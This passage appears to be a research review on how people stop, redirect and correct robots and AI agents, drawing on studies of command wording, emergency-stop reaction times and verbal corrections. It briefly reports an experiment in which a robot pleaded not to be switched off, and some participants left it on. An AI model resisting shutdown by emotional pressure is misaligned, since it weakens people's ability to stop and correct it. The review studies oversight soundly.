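A = (n₁/N)² + (n₂/N)² + …

This is the chance that two proposals picked at random are the same. In an invented example, 20 people propose a gesture for halting a drone. Twelve raise a flat palm, five cross their arms and three push both hands downward. Then

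A = 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² ≈ 0.45.

This formula allows the same proposal to be picked twice. A stricter version compares only proposals from different people and gives (12 × 11 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 2)/(20 × 19), or about 0.42. The difference matters in small groups. If all 20 people proposed different gestures, the first formula would still give 0.05, while the second would give 0.

The score also limits how well any single signal can do, because the share of people who chose the most popular one must lie between A and the square root of A. If A is 0.20, at most 45% of people chose the most popular word. So in the areas that Furnas and colleagues studied, more than half of new users would fail to guess even the best word.

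The remedy is to accept many words for the same thing. Furnas and colleagues, as quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau, report that well-made lists of alternative words can raise success rates by a factor of three to five.

### Deleting a memo and getting it back

Good and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between an action and its reversal. They recruited 67 people who had never used email, most of whom had some college education and little or no experience with computers. Participants received a list of tasks but no list of commands. The task descriptions avoided words that might suggest a command. For example, participants read that they should "get rid of" a memo and, later, that they needed it after all. If the program didn't recognize a command, a hidden operator could translate it, so most people could continue without seeing an error message.

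The counts below are of uses rather than people, and the last row applies the first formula above to them.

| | Getting rid of a memo | Getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| Commands counted | 143 | 70 |
| Different words or phrases | 12 | 16 |
| Most common | "delete", 67% | "retrieve", 37% |
| Three most common together | 83% | 77% |
| Agreement score | 0.47 | 0.22 |

People agreed much less about how to reverse the action than about the action itself. Some of the difference is probably due to the keyboard, which had a key labeled DELETE that the experimenter had shown them how to use for typing errors. Among the 47 uses of words other than "delete", the agreement score is 0.16, about as low as in the studies by Furnas and colleagues. Without the key, agreement would presumably have been higher than 0.16, since some people would have thought of "delete" anyway.

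Nobody typed "undo", but decades of software have since made the word familiar, so a similar test today might well find more agreement. Its familiarity also shows that people can learn a command that hardly any beginner would have guessed. One participant typed "do not discard", which a person would understand as a request to bring the memo back. An agent might apply it only to future actions and leave the memo where it was.

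The experiment didn't measure agreement on a stop command, because the email program did nothing that needed stopping. High agreement seems likely, since "stop" is the obvious English word and a raised palm is a familiar gesture. But each agreement score covers only one effect. If most people would also say "stop" when they want a pause, both effects could have high scores and the agent still couldn't tell which one the person meant.

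Good and colleagues had the same problem with two other commands. Their program used "send" for a new message and "forward" for passing on an old one, but participants usually typed "send" for both. The researchers eventually wrote a complicated set of rules that used the rest of the sentence to tell most of these commands apart. If a person says only "stop", there are no other words for a program to use. A designer could make the program halt first and then ask whether to keep the task.

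### When a command fails

One participant tried to delete a memo about morale with the first version of the program. After typing just "morale", the participant tried to "destroy", "erase", "throw away" and "clear" the memo. The program rejected all five attempts, and each time its error message gave only the word at which it had "stopped understanding". The participant never tried "delete", which was by far the most common choice.

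Failed attempts like these take time. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes 5 emails a second, each extra 5-second attempt would lose another 25 emails. A more informative error message may help people recover sooner. With the final version of the program, someone typed "delete memo on", was told that the command was too complicated, and succeeded with "delete memo 6". These are only two cases, chosen as illustrations, and the second person had started with a word the program knew.

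Changes to the program raised the share of the 1,070 spontaneous commands it could interpret from 7% in the first version to 76% in the final one. The 76% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used many of the same commands to improve the program. But in live sessions, too, the average share of commands interpreted correctly rose from 3% with the first version to 80% with the last. The most useful change was to accept the three most common words for each thing. A third of all commands required this change.

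The designers' original command names, which the researchers took from existing email systems, would have been a poor choice. Participants used those names only 26% of the time, and never for the command they gave most often.

Even the final version failed on about a quarter of the commands, and in many of these cases it did the wrong thing instead of rejecting the command. Several people typed "print" to see a message on the screen, and the program treated this as a request for a paper copy. Someone typed "To Dennis Wixon" to send him a message and got a list of messages already sent to him. When a program rejects a command, the user at least knows to try again. If an agent accepts a redirect but misinterprets it, the user may stop watching, believing that the problem is solved.

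A simpler remedy is to display the commands. Good and colleagues repeatedly saw people type back words that were on the screen, sometimes copying a whole line from a list of messages. An agent that kept the words "stop" and "undo" in view while it worked would spare its user most of the guessing. Smith and Mosier's *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1986) makes a related recommendation, listing low memory load among the objectives for controls that start, interrupt or end a transaction.

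The text editor Etude, whose design began in 1979, had separate keys for canceling the current operation, undoing earlier ones and getting help. According to *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, fear of making an unrecoverable error makes users too timid, and the undo key was meant to relieve that fear. If so, a visible undo command could affect how people supervise an agent even if they never use the command. They might let the agent do more, and might also watch it less closely.

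### Remembering a command later

The experiments above provide little evidence about how well people remember commands over weeks without using them, as an overseer may have to. Landauer and colleagues tested people during their first two hours of use, and Good and colleagues studied the first hour. Payne and Green argue that regular commands should be easier to remember, because someone who has forgotten one can reconstruct it from the general rule. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing people after weeks without practice.

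The participants also worked in calm conditions and didn't have to notice a fault before giving a command. In the commands shown from Carroll's game, the robot moved only one step at a time, so it never kept moving while the player searched for a word. A high score in these experiments should therefore be treated as an upper limit on how well people would produce the same command in an emergency.

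### Whether ordinary language removes the problem

Agents built on language models accept ordinary sentences, and a current model would probably understand nearly all the words that people used for "delete" in 1984. This removes much of the vocabulary problem, but users may still not know what they can ask for. Some participants in the email experiment tried to recall messages they had already sent, although the program had no such command. They could get back a deleted memo, so it was reasonable to expect the same for a sent one.

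A menu would have shown users that the command was missing. In an empty text box, users can type requests for actions the agent can't perform, and a voice assistant without a screen can present its commands only by reading them aloud. People can then fail because they request an unavailable action or don't think to request an available one.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, treat knowledge of the available controls as a separate design problem. They reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company. Their list of features has a user control category, which includes stopping or pausing the agent, taking over, demonstrating a step and reverting to an earlier one. The researchers imagined some features on the list rather than finding them in a product, so the list doesn't show that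 users can rely on all of them. It also combines stop and pause in one entry.

Cheng and colleagues point out that people can phrase the same request at different levels, such as telling an agent to click the back button or saying that they want to return to the last page. This difference could matter when a user wants to reverse an agent's work. If the agent has just submitted an order and the user types "go back", the agent could follow the instruction literally by returning to the previous page, without canceling the order.

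People also revise their instructions while giving them. In Thierauf's example, someone asks a robot for a red box and switches to a blue one in the same sentence. If the robot hasn't started, it can ignore the first request, but if it has, it may need a more complicated way to recover.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into operating other software, creating documents and providing analysis. They then watched 31 novice users attempt tasks of each kind with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, while thinking aloud, and interviewed them. The participants were generally impressed and mostly completed the tasks. But the researchers had chosen simple, doable tasks, so this success is weak evidence about what happens when an agent goes wrong.

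Shome and colleagues identify five barriers that these users met:

- What the agents could do didn't match what users thought they could do.
- The agents presumed that users trusted them without having earned it.
- They didn't adapt to the different ways in which people like to work with others.
- They produced too much communication for users to deal with comfortably.
- They lacked the "meta-cognitive abilities" (roughly, awareness of their own capabilities and limits) that working together requires.

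The first of these difficulties affects which commands a person will think of giving, and the fourth makes it harder to find the point where a command is needed. None of them is a difficulty with remembering a word. Shome and colleagues also cite earlier work that compares writing prompts to programming in ordinary language and found it challenging for people without technical training. A redirect is a short prompt, so it may be challenging for them too.

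What users learn about an agent can also go out of date. Shome and colleagues cite research in which people performed worse after an update to an AI model disturbed their understanding of it. The participants in the 1980s could rely on a command to do the same thing every time, but an agent that interprets sentences may respond slightly differently to the same phrase after an update, and users have no manual in which to look up the change. A fixed stop button avoids this problem if its effect doesn't depend on the model.

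A user can ask an agent in plain words what it can do, including whether a deletion is reversible. Nobody could do this with the text editors of 1983. But the fifth barrier limits how much this helps, because an agent that misjudges its own abilities may say it can undo an action when it can't.

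## Experiments on stopping a robot

A robot arm keeps moving while the person overseeing it reacts, so experiments can measure how late a stop comes as well as whether it comes. The early experiments concerned workers who stood beside an arm to program or repair it. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that such workers suffered 27 of 36 robot-related injuries in Sweden.

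### How far the arm travels

In 1984 Sugimoto and colleagues had people press a button on a teach pendant, the handheld panel used to program a robot. The button should have made the robot rise, but the robot moved toward them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they pressed the stop button 0.53 seconds after the movement began.

Helander and colleagues summarize this experiment without saying how many people took part or how much practice the participants had. They also give a more cautious figure of 1.42 seconds, which is the average plus two standard deviations. Japan's industrial safety association recommended a top speed of 14 cm per second for programming. At that speed, the arm would travel just under 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and a worker's face might be 20 to 30 cm away. At the American limit of 25 cm per second, the arm would travel about 35 cm and could hit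 the worker.

Even at the lower speed, the safety margin is smaller than it looks. The two figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds. If the times had followed a normal curve, about 12% of people would have reacted before the robot moved, so the actual times must have been skewed, with a tail of slow responses. More people may therefore have needed over 1.42 seconds than a normal curve would predict. The margin also protects only workers who try to stop the robot.

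For their own pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues told nine men, aged 20 to 60, to hit a palm button if the arm went past its usual end point. The men practiced on two overruns. In each trial the arm then made 20 to 30 movements, three of which went too far. These are the average results at three of the four speeds:

| Arm speed | Reaction time | Distance past the end point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm per second | About 400 ms | 6 cm |
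| 25 cm per second | About 310 ms | About 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm per second | About 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster to the faster arm, probably because its overrun was easier to see. As a result, tripling the speed increased the distance by only about 80%. Fast robots are still dangerous, since the distance grew and a faster arm also hits harder.

These times are much shorter than Sugimoto's average, even at a similar speed. The men in the pilot knew what kind of fault to expect and where, and at least one movement in ten was faulty. Sugimoto's participants were in the middle of giving the robot an order when it did something else. The setups differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to surprise, but a person supervising a household robot is more likely to be in the same situation as Sugimoto's participants.

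In the pilot, each reaction time multiplied by the robot's speed gives nearly the whole distance it travelled, so either the robot braked almost at once or the reported times already include its braking. A heavier arm, or one with a slower controller, would travel further before stopping.

### What a better button can save

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested people closer to non-expert overseers. He recruited twelve men aged 21 to 30 who had never programmed or maintained robots at work. They practiced 20 emergency stops and then made 60 test stops, using buttons of two sizes in ten positions on the pendant.

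Each man watched an industrial robot repeat a task while holding down a touch pad with three fingers. When the arm moved erratically, he let go of the pad and pressed the stop button. Timing began when his fingers left the pad, so the average times measure only the reach to the button, not the time he took to notice the fault and decide to act. They ranged from 0.110 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a small one on its left side.

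Buttons on the front were quicker because the hand could move in one direction, without reaching around an edge. The 1-inch button was quicker than the half-inch one in all ten positions. Both effects were statistically significant but small. A robot arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel about 1.5 cm farther with the slowest combination of button size and position than with the fastest. The larger button saved about 10 milliseconds on average, or about 2.5 mm of travel.

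In the pilot experiment, by comparison, reaction times fell by 150 milliseconds when the overrun became easier to see.

Collins assumed that workers with robot experience would be no quicker than his participants, since hardly anyone presses an emergency stop often. This is plausible for the hand movement, which twenty practice stops should be enough to learn, but less so for noticing the fault, because a robot programmer knows how the arm normally moves. The men in this experiment didn't need such knowledge, because Collins had told them that the robot was newly installed and often malfunctioned, and the faults were erratic movements in a task they watched repeatedly.

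### Movements that people miss

All these reaction times come from people who pressed the button, so they leave out anyone who didn't notice the robot move. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* raises this objection to the early research and suggests that the problem may be whether workers notice the movement at all, given how much attention their own tasks need.

The pilot experiment can't settle this. If each of the nine men did one trial at every speed, they saw 108 overruns in total. Helander and colleagues don't say whether the men missed any. Even if the men missed none, the true miss rate could be as high as nearly 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit, treating the trials as independent). At that rate, a worker who faced one dangerous movement a week would miss one or two a year.

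A 1988 experiment, *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, was better designed for this purpose. It set out to count how often people failed to respond to a movement they should have detected, and to measure how far the arm went when they did respond. The participants were nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30 who didn't program or maintain robots for a living. The experimenters varied the arm's speed and contrast. They also varied the penalty attached to a decision, which should change how sure participants needed to be before pressing the button.

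In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) asked five students and four industrial workers to detect unexpected robot movements under different working conditions. The experimenter varied the lighting, the noise, the contrast between the robot and its background, the arm's speed, where the movement began, and how much attention another task required. Beauchamp measured how far the arm traveled before the person responded.

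The arm moved further before being stopped when it was faster and when the other task was more demanding. It also moved further when the movement started at the edge of the person's view, or when the light was very dim (10 lux, about as dark as a candlelit room). Extra light made no difference above 100 lux, which is still dimmer than most offices. Dim light and poor contrast both seemed to make a fast arm even harder to stop in time.

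The effect of the second task is the most important of these for non-experts. People give work to an agent so they can do something else, and many will be reading or cooking when it makes a mistake. A reaction time measured on someone watching the robot is therefore close to a best case.

*Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only eleven studies of how people perform around robots. Experiments with nine to twelve participants can show that people respond later under some conditions, but they are too small to estimate how often the slowest or least attentive person would fail.

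### Switches that stop the robot when the hand reacts

With an emergency stop button, the robot keeps moving until somebody presses the button. An enabling switch, often called a dead-man switch, lets the robot move only while the worker holds the switch.

The modern version has three positions. The robot can move only while a light squeeze holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard. The hard squeeze stops the robot because a frightened person may clench a fist instead of letting go. With a switch that stops the robot only on release, that person would keep it moving.

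The switch removes the reach that Collins measured, since the hand is already in place. It may also remove part of the decision, because a startled worker can stop the arm before working out what went wrong. The switch could help prevent workers from pushing the wrong control, since they have no stop button to confuse with other controls. That mistake was a common cause of the fifteen accidents with 270 robots in a Swedish study that Helander and colleagues cite.

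A worker who doesn't notice the arm coming won't be startled, so they will keep squeezing the switch gently and the robot will keep moving. The switch therefore speeds up the response to faults the worker has felt or seen, but helps much less with faults they don't notice.

Beauchamp seems to have thought the switch protected people, since he recommended a maximum speed of 17 cm per second near robots that lacked one, instead of the American limit of 25. But he didn't compare people with and without the switch, so his thesis is evidence about speed. A direct test of the switch would require startling people while they held it and counting how many released it, clenched it or kept it in the middle position.

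Having to hold a switch while an agent works for an hour would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. A designer could instead ask the user to click every few minutes to keep the agent running, but people can learn to click without looking at what the agent is doing, which gives no more protection than a relaxed grip on a switch.

### Calling "stop" when the robot makes a mistake

Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, studied robot mistakes that people notice only if they know the robot's task. An arm that lurches past its end point is visibly wrong, but a robot that smoothly picks up a bottle looks fine unless the viewer knows it should have picked up a can. The 33 participants, aged 22 to 65, were mainly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, so they were hardly typical consumers, though the whole session took about 15 minutes and nobody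 explained what the robot's eyes were for.

Participants asked a two-armed robot to put one of two objects on one of two plates, and were to say "stop" if it made a mistake. Each person did six trials. In two, the robot did as it was told; in two, it picked up the wrong object; and in two, it picked up the right object but took it to the wrong plate.

The robot ran on a large language model, but a separate keyword detector handled the word "stop", so stopping didn't depend on the model's interpretation. When the word was detected, the program cut off the exchange with the model, had the robot put down whatever it was holding, and then halted the arms. People therefore needed to know only one word, and the designers had already decided how the robot should stop safely while holding a bottle in midair.

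The robot's head had a screen with a pair of eyes that turned toward whatever the robot was attending to. In half the trials, each eye also showed a mirror image of that object or plate. These are the average times at which people said "stop", counted from the start of the robot's action:

| Fault | Plain eyes | Eyes with a mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
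| Wrong plate | 15.8 seconds | 14.6 seconds |

These figures are measured from the start of the action, not from the first sign of a fault, so they aren't reaction times, and comparing them with the half second in Sugimoto's experiment would be misleading. The columns can be usefully compared with each other, though, and overall, people stopped the robot about 0.85 seconds earlier with the mirror images. They also felt they understood better what it was doing.

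They could have gained much more. The robot looked at the wrong plate long before it moved an object there, and the earliest stop for this fault came after 4.3 seconds with the mirror images and 14.1 seconds with plain eyes. Krüger and colleagues observed that most people with the mirror images seemed to notice the glance at the wrong plate but waited until the movement of the arms confirmed the fault. Their delay therefore apparently came from wanting more evidence before they decided to stop the robot.

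Waiting a few extra seconds for more evidence was sensible here, because a robot may look at a plate for many reasons and a bottle on the wrong plate does no harm. If the robot had been about to pour boiling water, the same delay would have used up the time available to stop it. Krüger and colleagues expect people to stop the robot earlier once they are used to its eyes, but their participants had only three trials with each version.

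The experiment is less informative about misses. Four faulty trials for each of 33 people should give 132 stop times, but the degrees of freedom in the analysis correspond to 128. Krüger and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the other four may be misses, failed recordings or something else. They also don't report how often people stopped the robot when it was right. Because two trials in three were faulty, participants had good reason to suspect the robot. An overseer who has watched a hundred correct placements would probably wait longer before calling "stop".

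### Stopping a robot that comes too close

People also stop robots that are working as intended. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid robot, 1.18 m tall and weighing about 30 kg, walk straight toward seated participants at 40 cm per second. Participants clicked a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The 41 participants were recruited from a university community, and 27 of them had never interacted with a physical robot. Each had one practice trial.

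People stopped the robot further away when its arms were stretched forward. With its arms down, it ended up about 62 to 66 cm away on average, measured from its center to the center of the chair. With its arms forward, it ended up about 98 cm away. The extra 31 to 36 cm made up for only part of the arms' reach. The hands extended 45 cm in front of the chest, so they came closer to people than the chest had with the arms down.

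Participants varied a lot in how close they let the robot come. The robot would have to keep 88 cm away with its arms down, and 1.47 m away with them extended, to stay outside the distance at which 80% of participants had stopped it. Gao and colleagues warn against treating these as fixed limits for everyone. System delay and the robot's braking also affected the measured distance. For example, if half a second passed between the click and the halt, the robot would have come 20 cm closer than the person intended.

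Since there was no fault to detect, the experiment can't be used to measure hits, misses or false alarms. Half the approaches took place in a narrower room, where 36 of the 41 participants said they felt more constrained and comfort ratings were lower. Yet Gao and colleagues detected no difference in where participants stopped the robot. A designer who assumes that users are content because they haven't stopped the robot may therefore be mistaken.

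The participants also had permission to stop the robot just for their own comfort. Stopping it was their whole task and disrupted nothing, whereas a stop outside a laboratory interrupts something that somebody wanted done.

### Reluctance to press the button

Stopping a robot had that sort of downside in *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025). Over more than a year of workshops, professional dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms while team members sat beside emergency stop buttons. The paper describes one occasion when somebody pressed a button and another when somebody nearly did.

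The operator pressed the stop button during a test in which the robot replayed a movement recorded on another arm that stood in a more open space. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside the robot, with their prostheses removed. About 17 seconds before pressing, the operator began following the end of the arm with her eyes. About eight seconds later, the dancer drew in both arms, and the person running the software made a worried noise and stood up. The arm then turned quickly toward the dancer's legs. About two seconds after that, with the arm close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button and said "sorry".

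Afterwards she said she had been afraid that she hadn't pressed the button properly, and had worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was enjoying it. Her hand had been over the button from the beginning, she was watching closely, and other people in the room were visibly uneasy. Few home users will be so well prepared. Her worry about interrupting the dancer may explain the delay, but she may also have been waiting for evidence of danger, since the arm became clearly dangerous only when it changed direction.

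Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practice to get the feel of the button. Practice should help with the first worry, as should a light or sound that confirms the press. The second worry is whether stopping is acceptable, which the people in charge should make clear beforehand.

In the other case, the arm touched the back of a dancer crouching beneath it. The operator tensed and her hand hovered over the button, but she didn't press it. She later said she had been uncomfortable, but this dancer liked to provoke and she trusted their judgment. The dancer had taken the risk deliberately and found the dance especially rewarding. The operator's decision therefore can't fairly be called a miss, but it required her to judge the dancer's intentions as well as the robot's movement.

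The team then discussed whether a robot expert or a dance expert should hold the button. A robot expert would know better what the arm could do next, and a dance expert would know which risks were part of the performance. The project chose these two incidents to illustrate themes, so they can't show how common such doubts are. But the people involved had a clear duty to press the button, so confusion about who was responsible is unlikely to explain their doubts.

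A robot can make people more reluctant to switch it off by objecting. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues gave 85 people the choice of switching off a small humanoid robot after they had done some tasks with it. The robot pleaded with 43 of them not to switch it off, and 13 left it on. People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike before it pleaded, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

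In an earlier experiment, "Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!" (2007), Bartneck and colleagues similarly found that people hesitated about three times as long before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot as before switching off one that was neither.

Nothing had gone wrong in either experiment. Horstmann's participants were free to leave the robot on, and doing so harmed nobody, so their choice isn't a failed emergency stop. Somebody whose robot was about to scald a child would presumably ignore its pleas. The result is more relevant when a fault develops slowly or is uncertain, and a person is already looking for a reason to wait. A button that stops the robot immediately would also give it no time to argue.

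People can also fail to intervene because they trust the robot more than their own judgment. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, even though half had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

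This experiment measured whether participants would follow a robot, and they had no command to stop it. They may also have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, or that an emergency robot knew about exits they had never seen. But in additional exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave through the door they had come in by, even though that required only remembering the way back, not understanding the robot.

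## Experiments on redirecting and reversing a robot

Redirecting a robot, unlike stopping it, requires a person to specify what it should do next. In *OpenZilo*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same ten people stop and redirect the same robot, so the two commands can be compared directly, at least when the new instruction is only "left" or "right".

Each participant wore a ring with a microphone and a motion sensor, and supervised a four-legged robot on wheels. A spoken instruction set the robot moving slowly forward. Participants then received four cues to turn it and a final cue to stop it. In one condition, they spoke the commands in Mandarin. In the other, they moved the hand with the ring, drawing a circle in the air to turn the robot and briefly moving the hand upward to stop it. The robot carried on in its new direction after a turn and didn't resume after a stop.

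| | Voice | Ring gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Successful stops (of 50) | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Successful turns (of 200) | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Median time from cue to standstill | 2.18 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Median time from cue to start of turn | 2.32 seconds | 1.74 seconds |
| Successful whole tasks (of 50) | 64% | 70% |

Turns failed slightly more often than stops, but two more failed stops in either condition would have erased the difference. Stops were also quicker, even though stop times include the robot's braking, while turn times end when the robot starts to rotate. Some of this advantage may come from the stop being predictable, since it always came after the fourth turn.

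A whole task succeeded only if the start, all four turns and the stop did. If the start always worked and the other steps failed independently, the expected success rates would be

voice: 0.905⁴ × 0.94 ≈ 63%

gesture: 0.925⁴ × 0.96 ≈ 70%.

The actual rates were almost the same, so the failures were spread over many attempts rather than concentrated in a few. With one try per command at the same rates, a task with ten turns and a stop would succeed by voice only about 35% of the time.

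The robot also failed to carry out some commands that the software had recognized. In a separate test of single commands, the software identified 94.8% of spoken commands correctly, but the robot responded correctly only 90.4% of the time. For gestures, the figures were 92.4% and 88.8%. In 15 of the 500 trials, the robot did something the participant hadn't intended. A user therefore has to check the robot's movement even if the software confirms that it recognized the command.

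Voice was slower than gesture mainly because the robot took longer to stop after the command ended. In the single-command test, the robot came to a stop 1.32 seconds after the end of a spoken "stop" and 0.49 seconds after the end of a gesture. At 25 cm per second, the full difference of 0.94 seconds in the table would add about 24 cm of travel. The larger emergency button in Collins's experiment saved about 2.5 mm at that speed.

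These results are probably close to a best case for non-experts. The participants were laboratory members aged 20 to 35, and Ding and colleagues don't report how much practice the participants had. The cues told participants when to act and which command to give, and there were very few commands. When Ding and colleagues tested gesture recognition on recordings, the better of their two methods identified 95.0% of gestures correctly from a set of four, but only 88.2% from a set of twelve. A system that lets people redirect a robot in more ways may therefore misread their commands more often.

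### Correcting a robot in words

A robot arm needs more varied corrections than "left" and "right". Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built a system called LILAC, in which the user steers an arm with a joystick and changes what the joystick does by speaking. Suppose the user wants the arm to put a book on a shelf:

1. The user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". From these words and the positions of the arm and the objects, the program works out which movements the joystick should produce. Pressing down, for example, might bring the robot's hand to the book.
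2. The book arrives at the wrong angle, and the user says "tilt down a little bit". The program looks for the most similar phrase in its training examples and changes the controls. Pressing left now tilts the hand.
3. Once the book is level, the user presses a button to drop the correction, and the joystick works as it did before.

In mathematical terms, the arm's movement is

a = Bz,

where z is the pair of numbers from the joystick, a is the six numbers that describe the change in the hand's position and angle, and B is a table of weights that the program computes from the words. A correction changes B, so words alone never move the arm. If the user lets go of the joystick, z is zero and so is a, and the arm stays where it is, much as a robot stops when a worker releases a dead-man switch.

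LILAC also uses a language model to determine whether a phrase's meaning depends on nearby objects. "To the left" means the same movement wherever the objects are, whereas "towards the blue marker" requires knowing where the marker is.

Twelve university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, tested LILAC. They had a written description, a video and one practice session for each method. They completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with either a similar joystick system that didn't accept corrections or a robot that followed the first instruction on its own. But some participants used corrections for most of the task, moving the hand along one axis at a time, so they were really controlling the robot rather than redirecting it. The study also can't show whether novices find the right words in time, because the arm moved only when they used the joystick.

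A later system, *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), lets a two-armed robot work by itself while a person calls out corrections. Learning from these corrections raised the robot's success rate by 20% on three long tasks. Even with a person correcting it live, its performance was far from perfect, because it couldn't always make the movement it was told to. Ding and colleagues found the same gap between recognizing a command and acting on it.

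### Correcting a robot by hand

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people from a university community supervise an arm that put colored shapes into matching holes. The arm gave way when it sensed a push. When the person let go, the program planned a new path from there to the nearest hole, so participants only had to leave the shape closer to the right hole than to any other.

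The participants practiced moving the arm and watched one good and one faulty placement. They tried two similar trials, then supervised 64 on their own. Half had a poor robot that would fail in 75% of trials, and the other half had a good one that would fail in 25%.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Sound actions that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

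Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the good robot and let more of its faults pass. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Signal detection theory makes the result more surprising. The averages in the table correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 3.3 with the poor robot and 3.2 with the good one, so both groups could tell faults from sound actions about equally well. But people with the poor robot wanted more evidence before they stepped in, with a criterion of about 2.1 compared with 1.3 for people with the good one. If both kinds of mistake had been equally bad, the best values would have been about 1.3 and 1.9, which is nearly the reverse. These figures are rough because they come from treating each group as a single person. Fatigue may also have played a part, because people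 with the poor robot had to push it in three trials out of four.

The result is some evidence against the assumption that people watch a good robot less carefully. But even the good robot failed often, and the participants had nothing else to do.

People also corrected the poor robot later than the good one. When the arm took efficient paths, they first touched the poor robot with about 5% of its path left on average, and the good one with about 14% left. A late push does no harm if the mistake is putting a square in the wrong hole, but it would come too late to stop the arm from knocking over a glass on the way.

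### Whose right, how far, from when and for how long

A push shows the robot which way to go and where to end up, but when the user says "to the right", the program has more to work out, including whose right the user means. If the user is facing the robot, the robot's right is the user's left. Cui and colleagues interpreted simple phrases such as "to the left" from the user's fixed point of view. But when people said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant it from their own point of view and others from the robot's. Naming an object, as in "towards the blue marker", avoids this problem because the marker's location doesn't depend on point of view.

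The program also has to decide how far the robot should move. Ding and colleagues set the distance in fixed routines, and with LILAC the user controls it by how long they hold the joystick. A robot that works from words alone has to turn "a little bit" into a distance. If it moves 5 cm when the user wanted 1 cm, the user has to make a second correction in the other direction, which takes time and can also fail.

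In the OpenZilo experiment, a turn requested by voice took a median of 2.32 seconds to begin. A robot moving at 25 cm per second would travel 58 cm in that time, so a user who says "turn right" on seeing a doorway may send the robot into the wall beyond it. To avoid this, the user has to speak early or name the doorway in the command.

The moment at which somebody steps in can also help the robot work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would correct an arm by hand for each possible goal. The program then reasons backwards. If all goals are equally likely to begin with,

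P(goal | time) ∝ P(time | goal).

Suppose the arm has just passed a red hole and is heading for a blue one, and that people grab it at that moment 60% of the time if they want the red hole and 10% of the time if they want the blue one. If somebody grabs it then, the red hole is six times as likely as the blue one to be the goal. In the experiments, timing helped the program identify the goal at the start of a correction but did little to pin down the goal's exact position.

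A user may mean a correction to apply once or every time. Someone who says "to the right" because a cat is in the way means it only for now. Someone who tells the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop probably means all laptops, and perhaps all drinks. Newer systems have to work out which the user meant, because they store corrections for later use. In older systems such as LILAC, each correction lasts only until the user drops or replaces it.

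*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes one such system, which keeps a lasting representation of the user's preferences and updates it from typed corrections. The study's participants included five novices, and everyone made two practice corrections. After a series of corrections, the robot had learned the intended preferences. However, participants saw the robot's path next to the correct one, and the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance. The study therefore tested whether people could describe a difference they were shown, which is easier than noticing that a robot is doing something they don't want.

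*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) sets out an experiment on carrying corrections from one task to another. A user watches a robot fail to place a cup upright and says, for example, "grasp the cup from the top". The robot saves this correction and may use it later when placing a box on a shelf. If there is little room above the shelf, grasping the box from the top could cause a new fault. The user might then have trouble finding the cause, since the correction was right when they gave it.

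### When novices step in and where they send the robot

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) directly compared novices with experts. The 27 participants were staff and PhD students from an Australian research agency and a university. Eleven had little or no experience with robotics, AI or similar simulations, eleven had some, and five had a lot. After a video, a practice session and two quizzes, each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Once per tunnel, they could mark a point on the map for the robot to go to. Until they did, the robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behavior.

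Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, and their timing varied less. They tended to act on obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall, while the more experienced participants gave it more time to free itself. Acting early on an obvious sign would be a reasonable habit for giving a stop command, though it would cause some false alarms.

The novices had more trouble deciding where to send the robot. They and the middle group often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and in one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage without recognizing the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues then continued the simulation to measure the effect of each intervention. After novices stepped in, the area the robot covered did not differ significantly from the area it covered without help. The other two groups did significantly better. In one of the tunnels,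 the robot did better alone than with human help.

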